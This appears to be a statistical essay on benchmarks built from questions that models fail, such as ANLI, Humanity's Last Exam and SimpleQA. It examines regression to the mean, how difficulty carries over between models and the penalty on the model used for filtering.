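A model's failure rate on an existing pool of questions is a poor guide to how often a motivated person can make it fail. On ordinary questions, RoBERTa failed to match the answer key exactly 13% of the time, compared with 35% for BiDAF, a fall of more than 60%. The writers' success rate fell by only about a quarter, from 59% against BiDAF to 44% against RoBERTa. Their questions beat RoBERTa more than three times as often as ordinary questions did, even though the overlap rule used to judge them was more generous to the model than exact matching.

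In samples of 100 questions per dataset, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the ordinary SQuAD questions and 8% of those written against BiDAF. The longest run of words shared by question and passage also fell, from an average of three words to about two. The instruction to avoid the passage's wording, rather than the model, may explain some of this difference.

The comparison between the three adversarial sets does not have that problem, because the instructions were the same. Questions that required comparing two things made up 11% of the BiDAF sample, 1% of the BERT sample and 3% of the RoBERTa sample. Bartolo and colleagues think BiDAF was probably worse at comparisons than the other two models. If so, the people writing questions against BiDAF found and used that weakness, and their questions partly reflect what that model could not do.

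### Dynabench

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) then turned the method into a general service, an open-source platform that runs in a web browser. People use it to try to write examples that a target model will misclassify but another person will not. The researchers argue that models quickly reach outstanding scores on fixed benchmarks but fail on simple challenge examples and in real use. If people keep collecting examples, each new model can become the next target.

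According to *Dynaboard* (2021), which describes Dynabench's evaluation service, the platform began with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech. AdversarialQA became the first round of the question-answering task, and ANLI's three rounds became part of the scoring for inference. *Dynatask* (2022) describes later work on the platform, including a collection of hate speech that uses emoji. Some task owners added prompts to the writing interface to encourage more natural and varied examples, which suggests that writers did not always produce them without prompts.

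### The gate of Humanity's Last Exam

ANLI and AdversarialQA relied on paid crowdworkers, whereas Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) took questions from experts and let through only those that a panel of models failed. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) first described the benchmark. *Nature* published a revised account in January 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors.

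Nearly 1,000 people from over 500 institutions contributed questions. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They also offered co-authorship to anyone who had a question accepted. About three quarters of the questions require a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple-choice with five or more options.

Before a contributor could submit a question, the system tested it on several models. Questions with an image went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview, making six models, four of them from OpenAI. GPT-4o also judged whether each answer matched the answer key. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, because it might have guessed.

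That allowance makes a large difference. Suppose six models know nothing about a five-option question and guess independently. All six would be wrong 26% of the time (0.8⁶), so a rule requiring every model to fail would reject about three quarters of such questions because of lucky guesses. A rule allowing one correct answer would keep 66% of them.

The main text of both accounts also gives another version of the multiple-choice rule, which is that the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. The two versions don't always agree. With five options, random guessing is right 20% of the time on average. One correct answer from six models is 17%, which passes both versions. One correct answer from four models is 25%, so an image question with that result would fail the guessing version but pass the other.

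The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the gate, or roughly one for every five attempts. Contributors could revise a question and try again, so one question may account for several attempts, and the ratio does not show that the models could answer four fifths of the experts' questions. Review then reduced the 13,000 to about 6,000 candidates. The public benchmark has 2,500 questions, and the organisers hold back a private set to detect models fitted to the public one.

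The questions then went through two rounds of human review. In the first, one to three people with graduate degrees scored each question from 0 to 5 and suggested improvements. In the second, the organisers and the most careful first-round reviewers chose the best questions, using a scale from 0 to 6. Phan and colleagues say they added human review after testing the questions on models because a question that stumps models might only be adversarial to them, without testing any advanced knowledge. The second scale includes a low score for such questions, labelled "Easy questions models got wrong".

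### SimpleQA's weaker rule

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe it as adversarially collected against GPT-4, but their rule did not require GPT-4 to fail every question.

The writers, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers, saw answers from four OpenAI models and marked each as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They could keep a question if at least one answer was incorrect. For most of the collection, all four models were versions of GPT-4 released on different dates. Towards the end, the researchers replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 to add some easier questions and make the benchmark able to distinguish smaller models. From then on, a question could qualify even if only GPT-3.5 got it wrong.

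Applied to the invented pool, the rules give very different results:

| An item stays if | Easy items kept | Hard items kept | Share of hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 4 models fails it (SimpleQA) | 241 | 298 | 55% |
| One model fails it (ANLI, AdversarialQA) | 70 | 210 | 75% |
| At least 5 of 6 models fail it (HLE, multiple choice, text only) | 0 | 126 | 100% |
| All 6 models fail it (HLE, exact answer, text only) | 0 | 35 | 100% |

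Real models, particularly successive versions of GPT-4, are more alike than those in the pool. SimpleQA's rule would therefore admit fewer easy items than the table suggests, and HLE's would reject fewer hard ones, but the order of the rules would be the same. In a benchmark described as "written until models fail", the share of easy items that a single model happened to miss can range from almost none to nearly half.

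### What writers learn to exploit

For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist spent several hundred hours labelling all 3,200 of ANLI's development items with the kinds of reasoning that lead to the right answer. A second expert labelled 200 of the items, and the two agreed on 92% of decisions about the main types.

Williams and colleagues expected writers to try many things and then converge on whatever the current reference model found difficult. If BERT was weak with numbers, writers would produce many numerical items in round 1. The next model would be trained on those items and improve, so the writers would have to find other weaknesses. Numerical items fell from 41% in round 1 to 20% in round 3, which at first sight fits this expectation well.

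But round 3 also introduced new kinds of text. Wikipedia articles often open with dates, while only 3.5% of the items based on fiction were numerical. Round 3's Wikipedia items can be checked separately using the published figures. Across all three rounds, 39.7% of the 2,200 Wikipedia items were numerical, and 200 of the 2,200 came from round 3. Subtracting the numerical items of rounds 1 and 2 leaves about 80 numerical items among those 200. The last column below shows the result of the same calculation for each type. An item can have more than one type.

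| Reasoning needed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% | about 40% |
| Basic inferences, such as negation and comparison | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% | about 42% |
| Working out what names and pronouns refer to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% | about 33% |
| Wordplay, rearranged sentences and implied meanings | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% | about 26% |
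| Outside facts and plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% | about 73% |

On Wikipedia texts, numerical items were as common in round 3 as in round 1. The apparent fall came from the new sources, and Williams and colleagues warn that the type of text probably has a large effect on their results. The small drop between rounds 1 and 2 could be due to chance. Nie and colleagues had found a somewhat larger drop, from 38% to 32%, when they labelled 500 items per round.

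The share of basic inferences rose from 31% in round 1 to 41% in round 2, which is better evidence that writers changed their approach. Both rounds used Wikipedia, and the difference is far too large to be chance. But the new reference model may not be the only cause, because writers in round 2 also had twice as many tries.

One inventive item has a context describing *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film. The writer claimed that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The model labeled this a contradiction, but both verifiers accepted it, since two films have that name and the year was 2019. The item takes some knowledge and a little arithmetic, but it depends mostly on the trick of using one title for two films. The claim is no longer true, because the films are now 48 and 22 years old.

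Writers may also reuse the kinds of question that models have already failed. Dates are the answer to a third of SimpleQA's questions, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*, partly because it was biased towards certain topics and contained redundant questions. It is plausible that writers repeated themselves because they were adapting to the models, although people paid to write thousands of checkable questions might do so even if they weren't trying to make a model fail.

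Reviewers for HLE were told to mark down questions that were hard only because they needed a long calculation or a computer program, since the models on the panel had no tools for either. They were also told to repair badly typed formulas and turn images into text where possible, because models often answered correctly afterwards. A question could therefore qualify because its formatting made models fail. The contributor guidelines encouraged some adaptation. When a model gave the right answer for bad reasons, the contributor could change the question, for example by adding more answer options.

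### What human checks add

The main argument for the method is that people can tell a hard question from a bad one, which a pass-rate filter cannot do. ANLI required two people besides the writer to confirm the label of every test item. The linguist in the study by Williams and colleagues later disagreed with the label of only 2–3% of the development items and found roughly another 3% ambiguous. The reference models had failed every one of the development items, so most of those failures were model errors rather than flaws in the items.

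For SimpleQA, a second trainer instead answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched. A third trainer then answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. The researchers inspected the 56 and found that 15 were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the third trainer's. The other 28 questions had real problems, so Wei and colleagues estimated the error rate at about 3%. Haas and colleagues nevertheless give incorrect answers as another reason for their revision.

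People can also produce hard items that no existing pool contains, and they can keep producing them. Nie and colleagues point out that if ANLI becomes too easy, someone can collect a fourth round. HLE's organisers have announced HLE-Rolling, a version that they will update regularly. The obvious objection is that collecting items this way is slow, and the average time per verified ANLI item rose from about 200 seconds in round 1 to 355 in round 2. Nie and colleagues answer that ordinary datasets need verification too, and that trying to beat a model gives writers a better reason to work carefully.

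Even when verification has confirmed every label, accidental cues in the writers' wording can still give away some of the answers. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all their data but showed it only the writer's sentence, and it scored 46% on round 2. It scored 49% when it also saw the context, and guessing would score 33%.

The checks also become harder as models improve. In AdversarialQA, a question passed if at least one of three other people gave a matching answer, and the share that passed fell from 88% with BiDAF to 83% with RoBERTa. The researchers removed the questions that failed from the validation and test sets, and acknowledge that some were valid. HLE has a more basic problem, because few people can answer research-level questions outside their own field. Reviewers had three to five minutes per question and did not have to confirm an answer if doing so would take more than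 five. The organisers relied on later audits to find mistakes, and estimate that experts disagree with the official answer to 15.4% of the public questions.

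## Three reasons a model fails an item, and what each does on a second run

A 0 in the response matrix records a failure, which can have three causes. The item may be hard for every model of similar ability, perhaps because it requires a rare fact. The model may have a weakness that other models lack. BgGPT, for example, got every "No" item in Web of Lies wrong. Or the model may have been unlucky in that run. Language models usually draw each piece of an answer at random from likely candidates, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

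Only shared difficulty should lower other models' scores in general. A weakness peculiar to one model lowers that model's score, and perhaps the scores of closely related models with similar training. The effect of bad luck disappears, on average, when the model answers again.

A single failure usually combines all three. Suppose models of a certain ability answer an item correctly 90% of the time on average, but one of them manages only 40%, and it fails in the recorded run. That failure splits exactly into three parts:

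1 = (1 − 0.9) + (0.9 − 0.4) + (0.4 − 0) = 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.4.

Shared difficulty accounts for 10% of the failures, the model's own weakness for 50%, and chance for 40%. A single run shows only the total. Researchers need to rerun the same model to identify the 40% due to chance, and run other models to identify the 90% due to either chance or the model's own weakness.

### Retest accuracy

Let p_i be the probability that a model answers item i correctly in any one run, and suppose a filter keeps the items that the model fails k times in a row. If the runs are independent, item i survives with probability (1 − p_i)^k. The sum of these probabilities over the source pool is the expected size of the filtered set. The probability that item i survives and the model then gets it right on a new run is p_i(1 − p_i)^k. Dividing the expected number of right answers by the expected number of items gives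 the retest accuracy:

Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^k / Σ (1 − p_i)^k.

Strictly, this is a ratio of two averages and not the average of a ratio, but with hundreds of items the difference is negligible.

In the invented pool, the model has a 0.9 chance of answering each of the 700 easy items correctly and a 0.3 chance on each of the 300 hard ones. The filter keeps the items the model fails on its first run, which are 70 easy and 210 hard. On a second run, the model should get 63 of the easy items and 63 of the hard ones right, or 126 out of 280 (45%).

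The model's score on the filtered set thus rises from 0% to 45%, although the model has not changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Selecting cases for one extreme measurement partly selects for luck, which does not repeat in the next measurement.

Requiring more failed runs removes most of the luck:

| Failed runs required | Easy items kept | Hard items kept | Accuracy on a new run |
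|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 300 | 72% |
| 1 | 70 | 210 | 45% |
| 2 | 7 | 147 | 33% |
| 4 | 0 | 72 | 30% |

Accuracy cannot fall below 30%, however many runs are used, because that is the model's chance of success on the hardest items in the pool. If success probabilities were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula would simplify to 1/(k + 2), and accuracy would fall from 50% to 33% after one failed run and to 12.5% after six.

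By the same calculation, a held-out model with the same probabilities also scores 45% on the 280 items. Its accuracy falls from 72% to 45%, so the difficulty transfer is 27 points. More generally, if two models have the same accuracy a on the source pool and their error correlation there is r, each scores a(1 − r) on the items the other failed. For the invented pool, this gives 72% × (1 − 0.375) = 45%.

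The shortcut also works for the two real models compared on BIG-Bench Hard, which had almost equal accuracies and an error correlation of 0.24. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B got 56% of all the items right, but only 43% (1,072 of 2,508) of those the Phi-3 model failed. These figures don't measure how the Phi-3 model would do on a second attempt at the items it failed.

### The reference model's second score

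Now suppose the reference model's failures within each class are fixed instead of random, so that it always fails the same 70 easy items and the same 210 hard ones. It still scores 72% on the source pool, and the filter still keeps 280 items, but on a second run it scores 0% on them. The held-out model still scores 45% if its failures within each class are unrelated to the reference model's.

The 45-point difference is the own-model penalty, meaning the extra fall that the reference model suffers compared with an equally able model that took no part in the selection. An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose half of the expected failures in each class come from items that the reference model always fails, and chance produces the other half among the remaining items:

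| Reference model's failures within each class | Its score on the recorded run | Its score on a second run | Equally able held-out model | Own-model penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chance | 0% | 45% | 45% | 0 points |
| Half fixed, half chance | 0% | 29% | 45% | 16 points |
| All fixed | 0% | 0% | 45% | 45 points |

The recorded results look the same in all three cases, so nobody could tell them apart before the second run. Comparing the held-out model's 45% with the reference model's recorded 0% would overstate the penalty in the first two cases. The size of the penalty for real models has to be measured.

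A model can fail an item repeatedly without having a serious weakness. Developers can set a model's temperature, which controls how much randomness enters its answers. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next piece of text, so its answers mostly repeat. If it slightly prefers a wrong option to the right one, it will choose the wrong option nearly every time, even though a small change in wording might reverse the preference. This failure recurs on a second run and counts towards the own-model penalty, but it is weak evidence about what the model knows.

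### Selection noise in ImageNet

Regression to the mean can distort a benchmark considerably even when nobody selects items because models failed them. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) studied ImageNet-v2, a replica of the standard image recognition test ImageNet. The replica was supposed to be about as hard as the original, but models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it.

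Its builders had tried to match ImageNet on selection frequency, the share of crowdworkers who agree that an image fits its label. They collected candidate images from Flickr, had about ten people judge each one, and used those judgments to choose images.

A frequency based on ten people is noisy, and the noise biased the comparison. The Flickr candidates fitted their labels less well on average than ImageNet's images, which had already been through a selection. A measured frequency of 75% was therefore more likely to be too high than too low for a Flickr image, and more likely to be too low for an ImageNet image. As a result, matching the measured frequencies produced a replica with lower true frequencies than ImageNet's.

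Engstrom and colleagues use two piles of coins to explain the problem. Coins in one pile always land heads, and coins in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in 1,024 of the fair pile. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, so only new flips can distinguish them. Similarly, only a new run can show whether a reference model's zero was partly bad luck.

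Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new judgements per image. The average frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for the replica, compared with 71% and 73% in the original measurements. The replica thus went from appearing two points higher than ImageNet to being 4.5 points lower. After correcting for the noise that remained even with 40 judgements, they attributed 8.1 points of an 11.7-point drop in model accuracy to this bias, leaving 3.6 points unexplained, with a margin of error of 1.5.

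They had also screened their crowdworkers more strictly, which may be why both frequencies rose. To rule this out as the explanation for the gap, they repeated the matching on the original judgements. With five judgements per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise was the cause. In another test, they used five judgements to select images and the rest to check the selection. Those five overstated the true frequency by two to three points.

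They also built a simplified model of the bias. In one illustrative version, with n judgements per image, a share n/(n + 4) of the replica follows ImageNet's distribution of frequencies and the rest follows that of the unselected Flickr pool. The ImageNet share is 71% with ten judgements and 91% with 40, so some bias remains even with four times as many judgements.

Selecting items that a model failed produces the same bias in the opposite direction. The replica's builders favoured images with high readings, and those readings overstated how well the images fitted their labels. When a filter favours failed items, the recorded failures overstate how hard the items are.

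### The launch scores of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam allows a rough test on language models, because its organisers used four of the models that had screened submissions to answer the finished benchmark. Phan and colleagues report these scores for the revised set of 2,500 questions. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini can't process images, so they were scored only on the text questions.

| Model | On the gate's panel | All questions | Text-only questions |
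|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | – | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | No | – | 13.4% |

The panel models did not score zero, which Phan and colleagues attribute to randomness in the models' answers. A model that failed a question during filtering may get it right later, and on multiple-choice questions it may guess correctly. The organisers left such questions in rather than filter more strictly.

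Randomness is probably not the whole explanation. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, and the gate allowed one panel model to get such a question right. If one of six models answered each multiple-choice question correctly, the panel models would average 4% from those answers alone. The most capable model would presumably get more than its share of them, which may have helped o1. The questions also changed after the gate, because reviewers asked for clearer formatting and the organisers later corrected errors. In the final evaluation, o3-mini replaced GPT-4o as the grader. The gate also sometimes marked a correct answer wrong, according to the instructions to reviewers.

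A question could also get several chances to pass the gate by luck, because the panel answered it afresh each time its contributor edited and resubmitted it. If there was a 50% chance on each attempt that every model would get a question wrong, the question would have an 87.5% chance of passing within three attempts, even if the edits didn't change its difficulty.

Still, luck can explain only a small part of the failures. GPT-4o and Grok 2 each got 97% of the questions wrong in the final evaluation. Grok 2 had no part in the selection, so most of the difficulty must have been shared by models of that generation. But in the invented pool, even a filter that required six models to fail would leave items that an equally able model gets right 30% of the time. The experts must have submitted many questions that these models had almost no chance of answering.

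The table is much less informative about the own-model penalty. On the text-only questions, the four panel models average 4.8% and the four others 7.9%. The gap of about three points could reflect a penalty, but it could also reflect ability, because the outside models include newer and probably abler ones. DeepSeek-R1 and the tested version of o3-mini both date from January 2025, after the panel models. Three of the four outside models are reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, compared with only one of the panel models, o1.

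Comparing models of the same type removes most of the difference. Among non-reasoning models, Grok 2's 3.2% lies between the panel models' scores of 2.3% and 4.6%. Among reasoning models, o1's 7.8% lies between the scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, and only o3-mini is far ahead.

Scores by subject suggest that o3-mini's lead comes more from mathematical skill than from a penalty on o1. On the text-only questions, o3-mini scored 18.6% in mathematics against o1's 7.4%, and 15.3% in physics against 6.9%. The two were level in computer science, and o1 was ahead in chemistry and the humanities. A penalty from the gate should have lowered o1's scores in every subject. It may have done so, with o3-mini's weaker general knowledge hiding the effect outside mathematics and physics.

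To settle this, the organisers would need to run all eight models on ungated questions from the same contributors. They could then compare each panel model with an outside model that scores equally well on those questions. The published scores are also too close to zero for fine comparisons. With 2,500 questions, a score of 3% has a standard error of about 0.3 points, the same as the gap between GPT-4o and Grok 2. The first version of the paper, based on 3,000 questions, gave 3.3% for GPT-4o and 9.1% for o1, so revising the question set moved some scores by more than that gap. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

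### Simple questions, asked repeatedly

The best way to measure how much chance contributes to a model's failures is to ask it the same question several times. Google DeepMind did this in November 2026 with a benchmark of elementary questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark in *Humanity's First Exam* as a test of reliability. It has 136 families of four closely related prompts, or 544 prompts in total. One item shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

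These questions are simple for people, but model failure was one of the selection criteria, so they are not a random sample of simple questions. Each family started from a seed prompt. The researchers ran every candidate seed four times on each of five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 3.1. They kept a seed only if at least one of those 20 answers was wrong. The seed also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and simple enough that a leading model's failure would seem absurd.

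Requiring only that at least one of the 20 answers be wrong is very lenient. If all five models answered a seed correctly 95% of the time, it would still have a 64% chance of qualifying, and at 99% the chance would be 18%. The filter removes many questions that models practically never miss, but it keeps many that they nearly always get right. The researchers had based their question categories partly on widely shared social-media posts about model errors, which are also filtered because people tend to share the one answer that went wrong.

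Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on families of four prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly in a single run. On the lenient measure, which requires only one success in repeated tries, they passed every family. On the strictest measure, which requires correct answers to all four prompts in all four runs, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gap between the two measures ran from 7.6 points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least reliable.

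If errors fell at random across all prompts, a model with 97% accuracy would give 16 right answers in a row only 61% of the time. The actual figure is 85.8%, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families. Every wrong answer falls in the roughly 14% of families that a model fails on the strict measure. About 3% of all answers are wrong, so the error rate in those families is roughly 3/14, or 21%.

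A filter based on a single run of one of these models would keep about 16 of the 544 prompts. If the errors were spread evenly within the affected families, the model would get nearly 80% of those prompts right on a second run. The true figure is probably lower, because some prompts in a family are likely to be harder than others. It would still be far above the 3% to 8% that the panel models scored on Humanity's Last Exam, where most failures recurred.

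The results don't show whether being used to choose the seeds lowered the five models' scores. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the three highest scorers were GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. None was among the five, but all three are newer, so ability confounds this comparison too.

Chance may determine whether a model fails one of these prompts on a given run, but the probability of failure depends on the prompt. Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and longer reasoning helped much less with those prompts than with text and symbolic tasks. If several models each fail a prompt 20% of the time, the prompt is somewhat hard for all of them, even though each will usually get it right on the next attempt.

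## How far difficulty carries over to other models

For two equally accurate models, the difficulty transfer is simply their accuracy multiplied by their error correlation. A more general formula also covers models that differ in accuracy. Suppose the reference model A fails a share a of the source pool, a held-out model B fails a share b, and their error correlation is r. By the definition of r, both models fail a share ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)) of the pool. The filtered set consists of A's failures, which make up a share a of the pool, so dividing by a gives B's failure rate on the filtered set:

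P(B wrong given A wrong) = b + r√(b(1 − b)(1 − a)/a).

The first term is B's failure rate on the source pool, and the second is the difficulty transfer. In the invented pool, both models fail 28% of the items and r is 0.375, so B's failure rate on the filtered set is 0.28 + 0.375 × 0.72 = 0.55, which matches its earlier score of 45%. If r were zero, A's failures would be no harder for B than a random sample of the pool.

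In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a study of how misleading cues affect multiple-choice answers, the correlation in right and wrong answers between pairs of the four models ranged from 0.40 to 0.52. If two such models each scored 62%, the four models' average on the English items, each would correctly answer 30% to 37% of the items the other got wrong.

How much difficulty transfers between two models depends on which one is used for filtering, even though the correlation between their failures is symmetric. Suppose a strong model fails 10% of a pool, a weak one fails 40%, and the correlation between their failures is 0.3. On the items the strong model fails, the weak model's failure rate rises from 40% to 84%. On the items the weak model fails, the strong model's failure rate rises only from 10% to 21%. Even if the weak model fails every item that the strong one fails, those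 items make up only a quarter of the weak model's failures, so the strong model still scores at least 75% on a set filtered against the weak model.

In *DRBENCHER*, Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026) ran two filters on the same candidate questions. Each question requires a model to identify something from clues, look up figures about it and do a calculation. Each filter dropped the questions that its model got right in at least five of ten attempts, first without tools and then with them. The filter with gpt-oss-120b kept 113 questions, the one with the weaker Llama 4 Maverick kept 193, and 89 questions survived both. Llama therefore failed 79% of the questions that gpt-oss failed, while gpt-oss failed only 46% of those that Llama failed.

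Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of filter model mainly affects how hard the benchmark is. The overlap between Llama's and gpt-oss's failures is consistent with that view but doesn't establish it, because the comparison leaves out the number of candidate items. With 1,000 candidates, Llama would fail 19% of the items gpt-oss failed by chance alone, and with 250 it would fail 77%.

The formula also applies to a second run of the reference model, if r is the correlation between its two runs. For equally able models, the own-model penalty therefore equals their accuracy on the source pool times the difference between the reference model's correlation with itself and its correlation with the other model. In the invented case where half of the reference model's failures are fixed, its two runs correlate at about 0.595, so the penalty is 72% × (0.595 − 0.375), the same 16 points as before.

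### Three runs or three models

A filter can test difficulty more strictly by running one model several times or by running several models. The two approaches give the same result if failures within each class of items are random, but not if each model fails the same items on every run. The table shows both cases for the invented pool, assuming that different models' failures within a class are unrelated.

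| An item stays if | Failures within a class | Items kept | Share of hard items | Score of an equally able new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model fails it once | Chance or fixed | 280 | 75% | 45% |
| One model fails it three times | Chance | 104 | 99% | 30% |
| One model fails it three times | Fixed | 280 | 75% | 45% |
| Three models each fail it once | Chance or fixed | 104 | 99% | 30% |

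Running the reference model several times removes items it failed by chance, but keeps those it fails because of its own weaknesses. A panel of models removes both kinds, provided the models have different weaknesses. If three versions of one model always failed the same 280 items, a panel of them would keep all 280, just as one version would.

A larger panel of reference models would shrink the filtered set further without lowering the equally able model's score below 30%. A better model would score higher. If it fails 2% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones, it scores 93% on the source pool, 84% on the items that one reference model failed, and 80% on the items that three failed, even though nearly all of those are hard.

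### Eighteen reference models on four datasets

The study by Phang and colleagues remains the broadest direct test of transfer. It used each of 18 pretrained models as both a reference model and a model under test. The models ranged from a small version of RoBERTa trained on very little text to DeBERTa, a newer design with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The four datasets were MNLI and SNLI, which test natural language inference, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, which contain multiple-choice questions about common sense.

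The researchers trained one copy of the model on a tenth of the training data, or on 5,000 items for the common-sense datasets, and used this reference model's embeddings for AFLite. They then tested a separate copy trained on the full, unfiltered training set. They repeated both steps with three random seeds and averaged the results. Because the tested copy was never the one used to select the items, a quirk of one training run can't explain an extra fall in its score, though a weakness that both copies share from pretraining could.

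| | MNLI | SNLI | Cosmos QA | SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest model, unfiltered | 60.2% | 73.4% | 41.6% | 42.4% |
| Strongest model, unfiltered | 90.8% | 93.1% | 87.6% | 81.2% |
| All models, after filtering with strong reference models | About 35–45% | About 35–45% | Mostly far above chance | Mostly far above chance |

Difficulty clearly transferred to other models. On all four datasets, they generally scored lower when the reference model was stronger. On MNLI filtered with the strongest DeBERTa model, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

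The weakest models were a partial exception, since they did slightly better as the reference models became stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest this may be because stronger reference models correctly answer many of the items on which weak models' simple rules fail, so the filtering removes those items.

The ranking of the models changed with the reference model. On the two common-sense datasets, better models still tended to rank higher, but on MNLI and SNLI, strong reference models scrambled the ranking.

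The change in ranking may be due more to how close the scores are than to unfairness, as Phang and colleagues point out. If the remaining items are so hard that every model is close to guessing, small differences decide the ranking. When eighteen models are spread over ten points, neighboring models are on average about 0.6 points apart. If a filter left 1,000 items, a score of 40% would have a standard error of 1.5 points, more than twice that gap. Seven of the models were also within 1.7 points of one another on MNLI before any filtering, so their original order was not very reliable either. The order changed less on the common-sense datasets, where scores stayed further apart, which supports this explanation.

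Nearly every model dropped in the ranking when it faced items filtered with its own base model. Many fell several places, and none rose. Noise alone would have moved some of the lower-ranked models up, so the own-model penalty is real in this experiment, though ranks exaggerate its size. With gaps of 0.6 points between adjacent models, a penalty of three points would lower a model by about five places.

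Phang and colleagues also tested models on human-written adversarial questions. They trained the models only on SNLI and MNLI before testing them on ANLI. About half of the models were at chance on round 1, and the stronger models did significantly better. On rounds 2 and 3, most were at chance and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large, the base of the reference models in those two rounds, scored markedly below chance.

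A model that can't solve the items should still get about a third of them right by guessing. RoBERTa-Large did worse than that, so it must have favored particular wrong labels. The other models, trained on the same data, did not do so to the same degree. The tested copy of RoBERTa-Large had not been trained on the additional data used for the original reference models, so the weakness probably came from RoBERTa's pretraining.

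The results for AdversarialQA were similar but milder. The researchers trained the models on SQuAD, and almost all scored above 20% in word overlap. Scores generally fell as the reference model became stronger, and better models still tended to score higher. But only BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large were both reference models and models under test, which is too few to reliably measure a penalty for being the reference model. A 2022 version of the study by Phang and colleagues adds TextFooler, a method that alters existing items until a model fails, and again finds that the datasets are harder and the rankings unstable.

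### Leaving one model out of seven

OpenTWBench tested this more recently on much larger models, with results more favourable to filtering. Huang and colleagues took one model out of their panel of seven, kept the items that at least one of the other six failed, and scored the excluded model on them. They repeated this with other members, but the published results do not include the seventh member, Llama-3.1-405B.

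| Held-out model | Source pool | Filtered set | Fall | Mean of the other six on the filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 83.9% | 75.4% | 8.5 points | 54.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 12.6 points | 56.2% |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9% | 56.1% | 14.8 points | 57.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 13.8 points | 56.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 15.1 points | 57.1% |
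| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 13.3 points | 54.7% |

Every model's score fell, and the items that the other six models all answered correctly were much easier for the held-out model. Gemma-3 failed 9% of those items and 44% of the rest, Mistral-Large failed 2% and 25%, and Llama-3.3 failed 16% and 47%.

The models' ranking also stayed almost the same. Nemotron and Gemma-3 changed places, although Huang and colleagues write that the ranking matches the original everywhere. The two models were 0.8 points apart before and 0.2 afterwards, on slightly different sets of items, so the change means very little.

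The paper also treats bias as near zero for the four middle and lower models because each scored within three points of the average of the other six. That comparison mixes selection effects with differences in ability. All seven models averaged 73.2% on the source pool, which puts Gemma-3 at 3.6 points below the average of the other six, but it was level with them on the filtered set. Llama-3.3 went from about eight points behind to less than two. All six held-out models improved relative to the panel, as would be expected if filtering penalized the panel's own members.

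Each model's score as a panel member gives a rough estimate of that penalty:

| Model | Held out | In the panel | Difference | Items that only this model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 75.4% | 74.6% | 0.8 points | 17 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 61.3% | 59.0% | 2.3 points | 63 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 56.1% | 54.3% | 1.8 points | 53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.3% | 53.1% | 3.2 points | 97 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54.2% | 51.8% | 2.4 points | 74 |
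| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.9% | 46.9% | 6.0 points | 191 |

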